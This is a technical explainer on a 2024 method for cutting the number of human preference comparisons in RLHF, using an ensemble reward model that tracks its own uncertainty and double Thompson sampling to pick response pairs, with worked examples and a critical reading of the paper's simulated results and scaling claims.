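# Epistemic reward models and double Thompson sampling for efficient LLM feedback

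## How preference feedback is collected, and the setting in which the method was tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score responses, and the scores are used to steer the language model toward responses that people are likely to prefer. The two responses shown to the rater are usually sampled from the language model with no further selection. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more selective method. It combines an epistemic reward model, which also estimates how uncertain its scores are, with a selection rule named double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible sets of scores at random and pairs the top-ranked response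 from each for comparison. In the paper's simulations, this method performed as well as the usual practice with about a tenth of the comparisons.

For each prompt, the system produces two different responses, and one rater chooses between them. The prompt and its two responses together make up a query. The rater's choice is used to train the reward model before the next batch of prompts arrives, so collection and training form a loop. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give two reasons for asking people to compare answers instead of writing them. They point out that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response, and that judging two drafts is much easier than composing an ideal one.

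The prompts in the 2024 experiments come from a dataset that Bai, Jones and colleagues built at the AI company Anthropic and described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model, asking for help with any text-based task. At each turn, the worker saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, and kept a comparison only if the worker had marked a preference stronger than the weakest option on the scale. The base part of the dataset contains 44,000 helpfulness comparisons.

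*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human preference labels cost about $1.30 per comparison, based on what an earlier crowdworking project spent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project, reported $0.10 to $0.70, but its team of fewer than twenty annotators labeled only 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. The 2024 experiments used about 40,000 queries. At these rates, that many human labels would cost between $4,000 and $52,000 and take a team of that size thirteen to twenty weeks.

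Having a language model label comparisons is cheaper than having people do it. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per synthetic comparison, and according to an AI judge, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data at equal budgets of up to $1,000. The case for using fewer human comparisons is therefore strongest when a developer specifically wants people's own judgments.

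### Scores, choices and two kinds of uncertainty

The link between scores and choices is an assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y to another response y′ is then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

If the two scores are 2.0 and 0.9, the gap is 1.1 and the formula gives a probability of 0.75 that the rater picks the first response. Scores of 12.0 and 10.9 give the same probability, because only the gap enters the formula, so a single score means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.29 if the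 rater picks the first response and 1.39 if the rater picks the second.

The assumption fit the Anthropic data reasonably well. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models only on helpfulness comparisons, the predicted probabilities closely matched how often crowdworkers made each choice.

A reward model's prediction can be near one half because raters really split on the pair or because the model has had too little data to tell. Dwaracherla and colleagues discuss one pair for which their simulated rater chose the first response 57.5 percent of the time. More data would reduce the uncertainty about that share but would not change the share itself, so the next label would still be close to a coin flip. After 100 independent labels on this pair alone, the standard error of the estimated share would be about 5 percentage points, which leaves some doubt about whether the first response is the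 favorite. After 10,000 labels, it would be about half a point. This reducible uncertainty is called epistemic uncertainty, and it is the kind worth collecting labels to reduce. A system that cannot distinguish it from disagreement among raters may keep requesting labels on pairs that people will never agree about.

Disagreement also has causes other than different tastes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often make up a preference on the spot, or answer without having one, particularly on questions of value. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0 percent of 75 cases. When their first preference had been slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a single rater's answers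 are noisy. Collecting more labels averages out this noise if it is random, but not if the answers depend on the wording of the question or the order of the two responses.

### The contextual dueling bandit

Choosing which pair of responses to show a rater can be treated as a bandit problem, a standard mathematical setup in which a learner repeatedly picks among actions with unknown payoffs and finds out only about the actions it picks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, describe the version that fits preference data, called the contextual dueling bandit. In each round, the learner receives a context, picks two actions, and is told which one won. For a language model, the context is the prompt, the actions are two responses, and the rater decides which one wins.

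Regret is the usual measure of waste in such a problem. In each round, it equals the probability that the best available response would beat the first response shown, plus the probability that it would beat the second, minus one. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.75, the regret is 0.35. If both responses are as good as the best one, each probability is 0.5 and the regret is zero.

Whether regret is the right measure depends on who the raters are. When a chat service occasionally shows its users two answers, both need to be good because the users came for help, so regret adds up over every round. A company that pays annotators loses nothing by showing them poor responses, provided the labels are informative, because it cares only about the final system. The 2024 test fits the second case, since it scores the system after a given number of queries and ignores the quality of the responses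 raters saw along the way.

### The 2024 test bed

Dwaracherla and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. The learner, which they call the agent, consists of a reward model and a rule for selecting pairs. It works with Gemini Nano, a small Google language model.

In each round, the agent received 32 prompts drawn at random from the training part of Anthropic's Helpfulness data. Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and the agent picked one of the 4,950 possible pairs. A simulated rater gave a one-bit answer for each of the 32 chosen pairs. The agent added these answers to a buffer that holds the latest 3,200, trained its reward model on random batches from the buffer, and used the updated model to pick pairs in the next round. The reward model was a small network of a few layers on top of Gemini Nano's internal representation of the text. Agents that track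 uncertainty used an ensemble of ten such networks.

The simulated rater was also a reward model, but much larger. The researchers took Gemini Pro, added a layer that outputs a score, and trained the whole network on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In 75.5 percent of the helpfulness comparisons held back from training, it gave the higher score to the response the crowdworker had chosen. Some disagreement is to be expected, since Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time.

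To answer a query, the simulator scores both responses, converts the difference between the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and draws the answer at random with that probability. This randomness is a strength of the design. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built simulated raters from prompted language models and found that a single, very consistent GPT-4 rater gave misleading results about which training methods work best. Once they added variety and random errors, the simulation behaved much more like the experiments with human labels.

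In the 2024 setup, two labels for the same query matched with an average probability of 0.62. If a share p of the labels favors one response, two independent labels match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.62 gives p ≈ 0.745, so the label noise corresponds to roughly a 75/25 split, or a score gap of about 1.1. The matching probability varied across queries, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Since it also cannot fall below 0.5, many queries must have had nearly even splits, while a smaller number had lopsided ones.

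The researchers interpret the noise mainly as disagreement within a pool of raters, because they think it unlikely that one person would answer the same query inconsistently if asked several times. The repeat comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that individuals do answer inconsistently. The interpretation affects what the labels mean more than it affects the experiment, because the reward model receives the same random bits either way.

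The researchers evaluated the agent on 2,048 prompts not used in training. Gemini Nano again wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the agent chose the one its reward model scored highest, a procedure called best-of-N, here with N = 100. The simulator then calculated the probability that it would prefer this response to a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts. A reward model that ranked responses at random would get 0.5. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that best-of-N can beat the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 99 percent for 100 responses. The ceiling in this test is lower, because even a clearly better response does not win with certainty.

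Training never changed Gemini Nano, so the win rate measures only how well the reward model ranks Gemini Nano's own responses.

The more common way to use a reward model is policy-gradient training, which adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoided it because it takes a lot of computation and its results depend on poorly understood settings that experimenters must tune by hand. This would have made it harder to tell whether a difference between two agents came from their queries or from the tuning. In best-of-N, the number N takes the place of the penalty. Increasing N makes the chosen responses follow the reward model more closely and move further from what the language model would otherwise have written.

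Earlier comparisons give this shortcut reasonable support. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the relation between the learned score and the true score looked similar under best-of-N and reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. In the human evaluations of Dubois and colleagues, a policy-gradient method won 55 percent of comparisons against a reference model and best-of-1024 won 51 percent. The main limitation of best-of-N is that it can only choose among the N responses the language model writes. An agent in this test bed can get better at recognizing good responses, but the language model that writes them does not change, whereas later systems update it too.

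### One simulator as both rater and judge

A simulator, rather than people, supplied the preference labels in these experiments. It also computed the win rates, so a high win rate shows that the agent has recovered the simulator's preferences. Simulated feedback is common because human labels are expensive, and Gao and colleagues used what they call a "gold" reward model for the same purpose. Researchers usually make the simulator much larger than the model being trained. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture in full, and that the difference in size imitates this. Here, the simulator used Gemini Pro, which is much larger than Gemini Nano, the model being trained.

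The simulator helps in comparing selection rules because it rates every rule's responses in the same way and gives exact probabilities, which removes a source of noise from the grading. The win rate also drops if the agent's reward model gives a high score to a response that the simulator rates poorly, so the setup can catch that kind of failure.

The experimental results would not reveal a gap between the simulator's preferences and people's. If the simulator favored long answers more than people do, the agent that learned this preference fastest would get the best win rate. The simulator's accuracy of 0.755 is only partly reassuring, because it was measured on response pairs from Anthropic's data, which Anthropic's models wrote, while in the experiments the simulator scored responses from Gemini Nano.

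The simulation also makes the agent's task easier, because the simulator generates labels with the same Bradley-Terry formula that the agent's reward model assumes. Human raters differ in expertise and attention, and Liu and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that a reward model that ignores these differences can end up biased. Uncertainty estimates might work less well when the model of the rater is wrong.

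Dubois and colleagues checked their simulator against people by training and evaluating several methods twice, once with simulated labels and judges and once with human ones. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94 among the methods they trained and 0.98 once they added existing models. The sizes of the effects carried over less well. Their best policy-gradient model won 47 percent of its comparisons in simulation and 55 percent with people. This difference matters here because a tenfold saving in comparisons is a claim about the size of an effect. The 2024 experiments included no such check against people. The same group's follow-up, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), again used one simulator for both labelling and judging, this time built on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

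## A reward model that represents its own uncertainty

The simpler of the two reward models in the 2024 experiments gives each response one score. Gemini Nano processes the prompt and response and produces an embedding, a long list of numbers from its last layer. A small network called a head, with two hidden layers of 128 units each, turns the embedding into the score. Training changes only the head's weights. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tried wider layers, up to 2,048 units, and saw no substantial improvement.

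This model is a point estimate: it gives a single value with no margin of error. Let R and R′ be the scores of the two responses in a query, and let c be 0 if the rater chose the first response and 1 if the rater chose the second. The loss for that comparison is

$$\mathrm{ce}(R, R', c) = -(1-c)R - cR' + \ln\left(e^{R} + e^{R'}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss introduced earlier, written in terms of the two scores. Training minimizes the sum of these losses plus λ‖θ‖², a penalty on the size of the head's weights θ.

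With only one score per response, the model cannot separate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among raters.

### One index for a whole reward function

An epistemic neural network (ENN) addresses this with an extra input z, called the epistemic index, and a probability distribution from which to draw z (Osband, Wen and colleagues, *Epistemic Neural Networks*, 2021). In a reward model, the score becomes r(x, y | z). Fixing z gives an ordinary reward model, and changing z gives a different reward function that is also plausible given the data. Ideally, these functions give similar scores where comparisons are plentiful and different ones where comparisons are scarce.

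Osband and colleagues illustrate the idea with a drawing that a network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with probability 0.5 each. If people disagree about the drawing, one person's label doesn't help the network predict the next person's, and each of the four possible pairs of labels has probability 0.25. If everyone sees the same animal and the network has not yet learned which, two labels will always match, so "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have probability 0.5. The two cases give the same prediction for a single label and differ only in the joint prediction, which covers several labels at once.

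Joint predictions make sense only if the same value of z determines the rewards of all the responses being compared. Suppose that response A scores 2 and response B scores 1 under one index, and that A scores 0 and B scores −1 under another. Both reward functions put A ahead by one point and give it a 0.73 chance of winning. A program that drew a separate index for each response could compare A's 0 with B's 1 and rank B first, although neither reward function does.

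### Ten heads, and the epinet alternative

Dwaracherla and colleagues used a particularly simple kind of epistemic neural network, an ensemble of ten heads. Each head has the same shape as the point-estimate head, and all ten share one frozen Gemini Nano. The index z is a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 10, and it selects the head that computes the score. Gemini Nano processes each response only once, and the ten heads reuse the result. Scoring 100 candidate responses therefore takes 100 passes through the language model and 1,000 passes through small heads.

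*Epistemic Neural Networks* is better known for another design, the epinet, which the 2024 experiments did not use. An epinet is a small network added to an existing one:

$$f(x, z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^{L}(\phi(x), z) + \sigma^{P}(\phi(x), z)$$

μ(x) is the output of the base network, and φ(x) is a set of features from inside that network, such as its last hidden layer. The learnable part, σᴸ, starts out close to zero. The prior part, σᴾ, has random weights that never change. The index z is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so the number of possible functions is unlimited, whereas ten heads give only ten. Before training, the output varies with z almost entirely because of the prior part. Training adjusts the learnable part so that the sum fits the data for every likely z, but the output still varies with z where there are no data.

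The base network runs once per input, and only the small add-on runs again for each new z. On ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, Osband and colleagues found that an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Unlike those 100 networks, the ten heads used in 2024 already shared one language model, so an epinet would have saved much less computation there.

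Epinets had already worked with a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) added one to BERT, an earlier Google model, and used it to choose training examples, which matched baseline performance with half the data. Ensembles also improved the choice of examples in that work, but they required more computation. The 2026 follow-up by Asghari and colleagues still used an ensemble and enlarged it to 100 heads, which increased the size of a nine-billion-parameter model by well under 5 percent.

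### Training the heads and keeping them different

All ten heads learn from the same comparisons, so something has to stop them from becoming ten copies of one model. Writing 𝒟 for the set of comparisons, the loss for the ensemble is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \lambda\,\lVert\theta - \tilde\theta\rVert_2 + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{z=1}^{10}\;\sum_{(x,y,y',c)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathrm{ce}\big(r(x,y \mid z),\, r(x,y' \mid z),\, c\big)$$

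The second term is the comparison loss from the point-estimate model, averaged over the heads. The first term grows as the weights θ move away from their random initial values θ̃. The point-estimate model's penalty pulls weights toward zero, so it would pull all ten heads toward the same place. The new penalty pulls each head toward its own initial weights instead. Each head moves away from those weights to fit the comparisons but otherwise stays near them, so the heads' predictions still differ on responses unlike any that raters have compared.

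The idea comes from *Hypermodels for Exploration* (Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues, 2020), which interprets the random starting weights as a draw from a prior distribution, a description of what is plausible before any data arrive. To see how the pull works, suppose each head has a single weight and estimates one number from n noisy measurements by minimizing the squared errors plus λ times the squared distance from its own starting value. The resulting estimate is a weighted average of the starting value and the mean of the measurements, with weight λ/(n + λ) on the starting value. With λ = 10, the spread among the heads falls to half its original size after 10 measurements and to a tenth after 90.

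The spread shrinks too fast. If λ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, Bayes' rule gives a spread proportional to the square root of λ/(n + λ), which is still about a third of the original after 90 measurements. The heads are overconfident in this example because they all fit the same noise. *Hypermodels for Exploration* corrects for this by adding different random noise to the training targets for each index, but the 2024 loss has no such noise. Osband and colleagues note that randomly perturbing the loss can help when labels are noisy and the amount of noise varies across inputs, which is a fair description of preference labels. The 2024 team did tune an output scale that controls how much the heads differ, which may have made up for some of the overconfidence.

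The pull weakens as data accumulate. At each training step, which uses 32 comparisons, the researchers set its strength, λ, to 32λ′/|𝒟|, where |𝒟| is the number of comparisons collected so far and λ′ is a constant that they tuned. λ therefore falls from λ′ after the first 32 comparisons to λ′/1,250 after 40,000. This keeps the prior's total weight constant as the evidence grows.

However, the schedule does not quite match the buffer. The buffer holds only the latest 3,200 comparisons, so the training data stops growing after 100 rounds, while the pull keeps weakening. At 40,000 queries, the buffer contains 8 percent of the comparisons raters have made, and the earlier ones affect the model only through their past influence on its weights.

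Random starting weights may also give an ensemble too little variety to begin with. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) tested several designs on small reinforcement-learning problems. Ensembles whose members differed only in their starting weights behaved much like a single network, while ensembles with a fixed random network added to each member did far better on problems that required exploration. *Hypermodels for Exploration* explains that starting weights alone can represent a wide range of possibilities only if they are large, and networks with large starting weights train slowly. The 2024 ensemble falls between these two designs because it has the pull toward the starting weights but no separate fixed networks. Asghari and colleagues added a fixed network to each of their 100 heads.

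### A constant that the loss does not detect

The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss. This is harmless for a single reward model, but in an ensemble, each head can drift to a different level. Suppose one head scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 6 and 5. Both predict the same 0.73 chance that the first response wins, but the gap between its raw scores, 1 and 6, looks like high uncertainty.

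Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that drift makes the median or minimum of raw scores across an ensemble meaningless. They add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which keeps every head's scores centered near zero. The 2024 loss has no centering term, and it doesn't need one as long as the selection rule uses only rankings or score gaps within a head. Drift adds the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt, so the rankings and gaps don't change. Double Thompson sampling meets this condition because it takes the top-ranked response from each of two heads. A method that uses the spread of a response's raw scores as its uncertainty does need centering.

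### How good the uncertainty estimates are

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared their ensemble with the point-estimate model after training each on 40,000 queries. The two had about the same marginal loss, which measures error on one query at a time, but the ensemble had much lower dyadic joint loss, which measures error on predictions for several labels together.

Suppose that two queries each set a longer response against a shorter one, and the reward model has not yet learned whether raters prefer longer responses. Five of the ensemble's ten heads give the longer response a 0.9 chance of winning in both queries, and the other five give it a 0.1 chance in both. The average is 0.5 for each query, the same as for a point-estimate model that predicts 0.5. The point-estimate model gives the longer response a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of winning both times. The ensemble gives it the average of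 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41.

| Outcome of the two queries | Point estimate: probability (loss) | Ensemble: probability (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins both | 0.25 (1.39) | 0.41 (0.89) |
| Longer wins the first, shorter the second | 0.25 (1.39) | 0.09 (2.41) |

The ensemble does better if raters have a consistent preference it hasn't learned yet, and worse if they choose at random. Disagreement among the heads therefore lowers the joint loss only when it reflects uncertainty that more labels would resolve.

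"Dyadic" refers to how the test picks its queries. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, observed that randomly drawn queries usually have so little in common that the joint loss adds almost nothing to the marginal loss. In one of their tests, with only five-dimensional inputs, batches of 10,000 random inputs could not clearly separate an ideal predictor from one that always predicted 0.5. They instead draw two inputs at random and build each batch by repeatedly sampling from those two, which made batches of ten enough to separate the predictors. They describe the method as a heuristic and acknowledge that a model could do well on it and still make poor joint predictions over larger sets.

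There is some evidence that joint loss is the right thing to measure. In a simulated bandit problem with 1,000 actions, *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* found a correlation of 0.73 between the quality of a model's joint predictions and its performance, compared with −0.01 for marginal predictions. The 2024 result is modest, because a point-estimate model treats all labels as independent and is easy to beat on joint loss. The researchers call it a sanity check. They also used the dyadic loss to choose both models' learning rates.

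They also varied the number of heads. Double Thompson sampling performed better as the ensemble grew, but the gains leveled off at around ten heads, so they used ten. Ten heads still may not capture all the uncertainty, because they share one frozen embedding. If Gemini Nano's embedding leaves out something that raters care about, every head will miss it, and adding more heads won't reveal the gap.

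Eisenstein and colleagues measured a milder form of this problem. For each of three tasks, one of which used Anthropic's helpfulness data, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained language models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models with the same pretraining rated its pick higher than models with different pretraining did, a sign that shared pretraining produces shared errors. Ensembles of separately pretrained models also generalized better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. The ten heads from 2024 have even more in common because they share the language model's weights.

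*RewardUQ* (2026) compared this kind of ensemble with three other ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Two of the four methods used a frozen embedding. One was an ensemble of 20 heads, with a pull toward the starting weights and a centering term, and the other was a single linear layer with a formula for its uncertainty. The other two methods adapted the language model itself. One trained an ensemble of small add-ons to its layers, and the other switched off random units to produce varying scores. *RewardUQ* trained all four on three preference datasets and ranked them by a score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes. No method won consistently. The linear layer came first in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one dataset.

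The choice of language model mattered more. Both frozen-embedding methods did much better on models already tuned for reward modeling, here on about 26 million preference pairs. On general-purpose models, they fell behind the two methods that adapt the language model. *RewardUQ* did not test whether better scores lead to better query selection, so its ranking may not carry over to the 2024 task. Still, Dwaracherla and colleagues built their heads on Gemini Nano, the kind of general-purpose model on which *RewardUQ* found such heads weakest. Embeddings from a tuned reward model might have given them better uncertainty estimates with little extra effort.

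## Four ways to choose the pair, and how they compared in 2024

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four rules for choosing the two responses in a query. Passive exploration does not use the reward model. Boltzmann exploration uses the point-estimate model, which gives each response a single score. Infomax and double Thompson sampling (double TS) use the ensemble of ten heads.

### How each rule works

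Under passive exploration, the language model generates one response to the prompt, then generates more until one differs from the first. This takes about two responses per prompt, while the three active rules start from 100 candidates. Over 40,000 queries, that is roughly 80,000 responses against 4 million, so the active rules save raters' time but use more computing time.

Boltzmann exploration gives each of the 100 candidates a probability that rises with its score:

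$$q_n = \frac{e^{r_n/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{100} e^{r_m/\tau}}$$

Here rₙ is the score of candidate n, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The rule draws two different candidates with these probabilities. At very high temperatures, all candidates are about equally likely, so the rule amounts to passive exploration. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks the two highest-scoring candidates.

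Infomax looks for the pair on which the heads disagree most:

1. Draw 30 epistemic indices, each of which selects one of the ten heads.
2. For every pair of candidates, calculate each selected head's probability that a rater would prefer the first response to the second.
3. Calculate the variance of these probabilities, and choose the pair with the largest variance.

If every head predicts an even split, the variance is zero, so infomax avoids pairs where the model has already learned that raters disagree.

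The 2024 pseudocode gives the probability in step 2 as R/(R + R′), where R and R′ are the two scores. This omits the exponentials that the training loss implies. Scores can be negative, and for scores of 3 and −2 the printed formula gives 3, which is not a probability. The omission looks like a misprint, since Asghari and colleagues include the exponentials in their 2026 version of the rule.

Double TS looks for two responses that each have some chance of being the best:

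1. Draw a head at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. Draw a head again and take its highest-scoring response.
3. If this is the same response as before, repeat step 2, up to 30 times.
4. After 30 failures, choose the second response at random from the candidates.

A response's chance of being picked first equals the share of heads that rank it highest. If all ten heads rank the same response highest, every redraw returns that response, and it is paired with a random one. If nine of the ten rank it highest and the first draw selects it, all 30 redraws return the same response about 4 percent of the time.

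### Where double Thompson sampling comes from

Thompson sampling goes back to a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson on judging which of two unknown probabilities is larger. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* describes it as choosing an action at random "according to the probability it is optimal". The learner draws one set of values that is plausible given the data and takes the action that is best under them. It therefore keeps trying options that might be best and rarely tries those that almost certainly are not. Exact draws are too hard to compute for large neural networks, so the 2024 method draws an epistemic index instead.

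*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) adapts Thompson sampling to a learner that compares two options at a time from a fixed set. The algorithm counts how often each option has beaten each other option and uses the counts to form a distribution over the win probability for each pair. It draws a win probability for each pair and picks as its first option the one that beats the most others under these draws. It then makes new draws and picks as its second the option with the highest drawn probability of beating the first. At both steps, it uses confidence bounds to rule out some options.

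The 2024 rule keeps the two independent draws but changes most of the rest. It replaces the win counts for each pair with a network that applies what it learned from other prompts, because every prompt brings 100 new responses. It chooses the second response as the winner of a fresh overall ranking, whereas Wu and Liu choose it by its chances of beating the first. They also allow an option to be compared with itself, which gives zero regret once the learner has found the winner. The 2024 rule forbids this because such a comparison would give the reward model no information. Wu and Liu proved that their algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the proof relies on the counts and confidence bounds and does not cover the 2024 version.

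The redrawing step matches a method from Russo's *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (2016), which aims to find the best of several options with few measurements. Ordinary Thompson sampling is slow at this because once one option looks best, nearly every draw favors it, and the learner rarely measures the others. Russo's version redraws until a different option comes out on top, then flips a coin to decide which of the two to measure. A preference query doesn't need the coin flip because it compares both options at once. Russo focuses on the quality of the final choice, which is also what the 2024 test measured, rather than on regret along the way.

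### One prompt, four responses

Suppose that an ensemble of three heads scores four responses to a prompt as follows:

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.90 |
| D | −2 | 1.5 | −2 | −0.83 |

Boltzmann exploration needs one score per response, so here it uses the mean scores. At a temperature of 1, its first draw is A with probability 0.37, C with 0.34, B with 0.27 and D with 0.02. At a temperature of 0.01, it almost always picks A and C. All three heads score A 0.1 higher than C, which gives A a 0.525 chance of winning. The label would be close to a coin flip and would not help show which head is right.

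Head 1 ranks B first and the other two heads rank A first, so double TS picks A and B, apart from a chance of a few in a million that all 30 redraws fail. No head ranks C first, although C's mean is higher than B's.

Infomax picks B and D, although no head ranks D first, because the heads' predictions vary more for this pair than for A and B. The three heads give B a 0.99, 0.38 and 0.95 chance of beating D, with a variance of about 0.119. They give A a 0.27, 0.73 and 0.73 chance of beating B, with a variance of 0.071.

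We can compare the two queries by treating the heads as three equally likely hypotheses and updating their probabilities with Bayes' rule. In the double TS query, if the rater prefers B to A, the probability of head 1 rises from 0.33 to 0.58. B's expected reward rises from 1.67 to 2.15, which is above A's, so the agent would now return B. The infomax query, which compares B and D, is more informative about the heads, but A keeps the highest expected reward whichever response the rater prefers, so the agent would still return A.

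In the experiments, the benefit is less direct. Over 40,000 queries, the agent receives each training prompt about once on average, and the researchers test it on other prompts, so finding the best response to a training prompt has no value in itself. The case for double TS must be that comparing strong responses teaches the network to rank strong responses in general, which best-of-100 requires. Labels on poor responses could be just as useful if what the network learned from them also applied to good ones.

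### The results

Dwaracherla and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds. Active exploration learned faster than passive exploration and reached higher win rates, and double TS performed best overall. Boltzmann exploration performed best among the rules that don't use uncertainty estimates.

Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double TS. The researchers suggest that it kept choosing pairs for the information they would provide, whether or not that information helped identify good responses, as with D in the example. This would fit the timing, because almost any label is useful at the start, while later gains depend on telling the best responses apart. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and later experiments with similar rules produced different rankings.

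The researchers ran each agent with its own best settings, after trying five regularization strengths and three numbers of training steps per round, plus three output scales for the ensembles. Infomax benefited from more training steps, whereas the other agents began to overfit. Such tuning would be expensive with human raters. The reward model influences which queries the agent selects, so testing each setting fairly requires a separate set of labels.

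For Boltzmann exploration, the team tried eight temperatures from 0 to 1,000. Low temperatures worked best, and very high ones performed like passive exploration, as expected from the formula. A variant that always includes the top-scoring response and draws only the second by temperature did no better after tuning. Together, the two versions range from pairing the two best responses to pairing the best with a random one or choosing both at random. The researchers conclude that Boltzmann exploration does about as well as one can hope with a single score per response. That is a strong conclusion to draw from these tests, which do not cover, for example, a rule that also considers how much the two texts differ.

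Part of the gap between Boltzmann exploration and double TS may come from the reward model rather than the selection rule, because double TS used ten heads instead of one, and averaging several heads can itself improve a reward model. This effect probably explains only a small part of the gap, since the two kinds of model had about the same marginal loss after 40,000 queries. Infomax also used an ensemble and still fell behind.

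To illustrate how uncertainty helps, the researchers tracked the agents' predictions for one test prompt, comparing the response double TS arrived at with the one Boltzmann exploration arrived at. The simulator prefers the double TS response 57.5 percent of the time. The double TS agent's prediction sometimes fell below one half, favoring the wrong response, but the upper end of its two-standard-deviation interval stayed above one half. After 40,000 queries, its prediction was back above one half, while the Boltzmann agent's was below. The researchers credit the recovery to double TS resolving its remaining uncertainty.

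The case is weak evidence for that explanation. The prompt came from the test set, so neither agent received labels for it, and the recovery must have come from labels on other prompts. Each agent returns the response its own model scores highest, so the double TS model had to end up favoring the first response and the Boltzmann model the second. The only independent evidence is that the simulator also favors the first response, by a modest margin.

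### Why the curves flatten, and what that means for the tenfold saving

All four win-rate curves appear to level off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's capacity, roughly the number of parameters it can effectively learn from feedback. A model with limited capacity eventually stops improving, however many labels it receives. Wider heads brought no substantial improvement, so their size is probably not the limit. The frozen embedding is a more likely limit, and the researchers expect that training the language model's own weights would improve performance.

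The buffer may matter as much, because the training data stop growing once it holds 3,200 comparisons. Best-of-100 has the same upper limit under every rule, so that limit cannot explain why some curves level off below others.

The buffer also complicates the main result. Double TS needed about 3,000 queries to reach the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Those 3,000 labels fit in the buffer, so the double TS agent was training on all its data, while the passive agent was training on its latest 3,200 labels and had discarded nearly nine tenths of its data. The discarded labels had already influenced the passive agent's weights, but it might have reached the same win rate sooner if it had kept them, and the difference in queries would then be smaller. The estimate is also sensitive to noise, because where a curve is nearly flat, a small error in the win rate can change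 the estimated number of queries by thousands.

### From a tenfold saving to "decades"

The researchers also plotted how many queries double TS and each alternative needed to reach the same win rates. They call the plots "not conclusive", but they describe the curves as concave (bending downward) and infer that the advantage of efficient exploration grows with the amount of feedback. They suggest that with billions of interactions the advantage might reach several orders of magnitude and bring superhuman creativity forward by decades.

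The paper's text puts double TS on the horizontal axis, but its argument works only if the alternative is on that axis, which is presumably what the researchers meant. With double TS on the horizontal axis, a concave curve from the origin would mean that the alternative needs fewer and fewer queries for each double TS query, so double TS's advantage would shrink.

Even then, concavity does not imply savings of several orders of magnitude. Suppose double TS needs √(300n) queries to match n passive queries. It would then need 3,000 to match 30,000, a tenfold saving, and about 950,000 to match 3 billion, a saving of more than 3,000-fold. Now suppose the curve is the same up to n = 30,000 and then continues as a straight line with the slope it has there, 0.05. This curve is also concave, but the saving never exceeds twentyfold. Data that end at 30,000 passive queries would fit both curves equally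 well.

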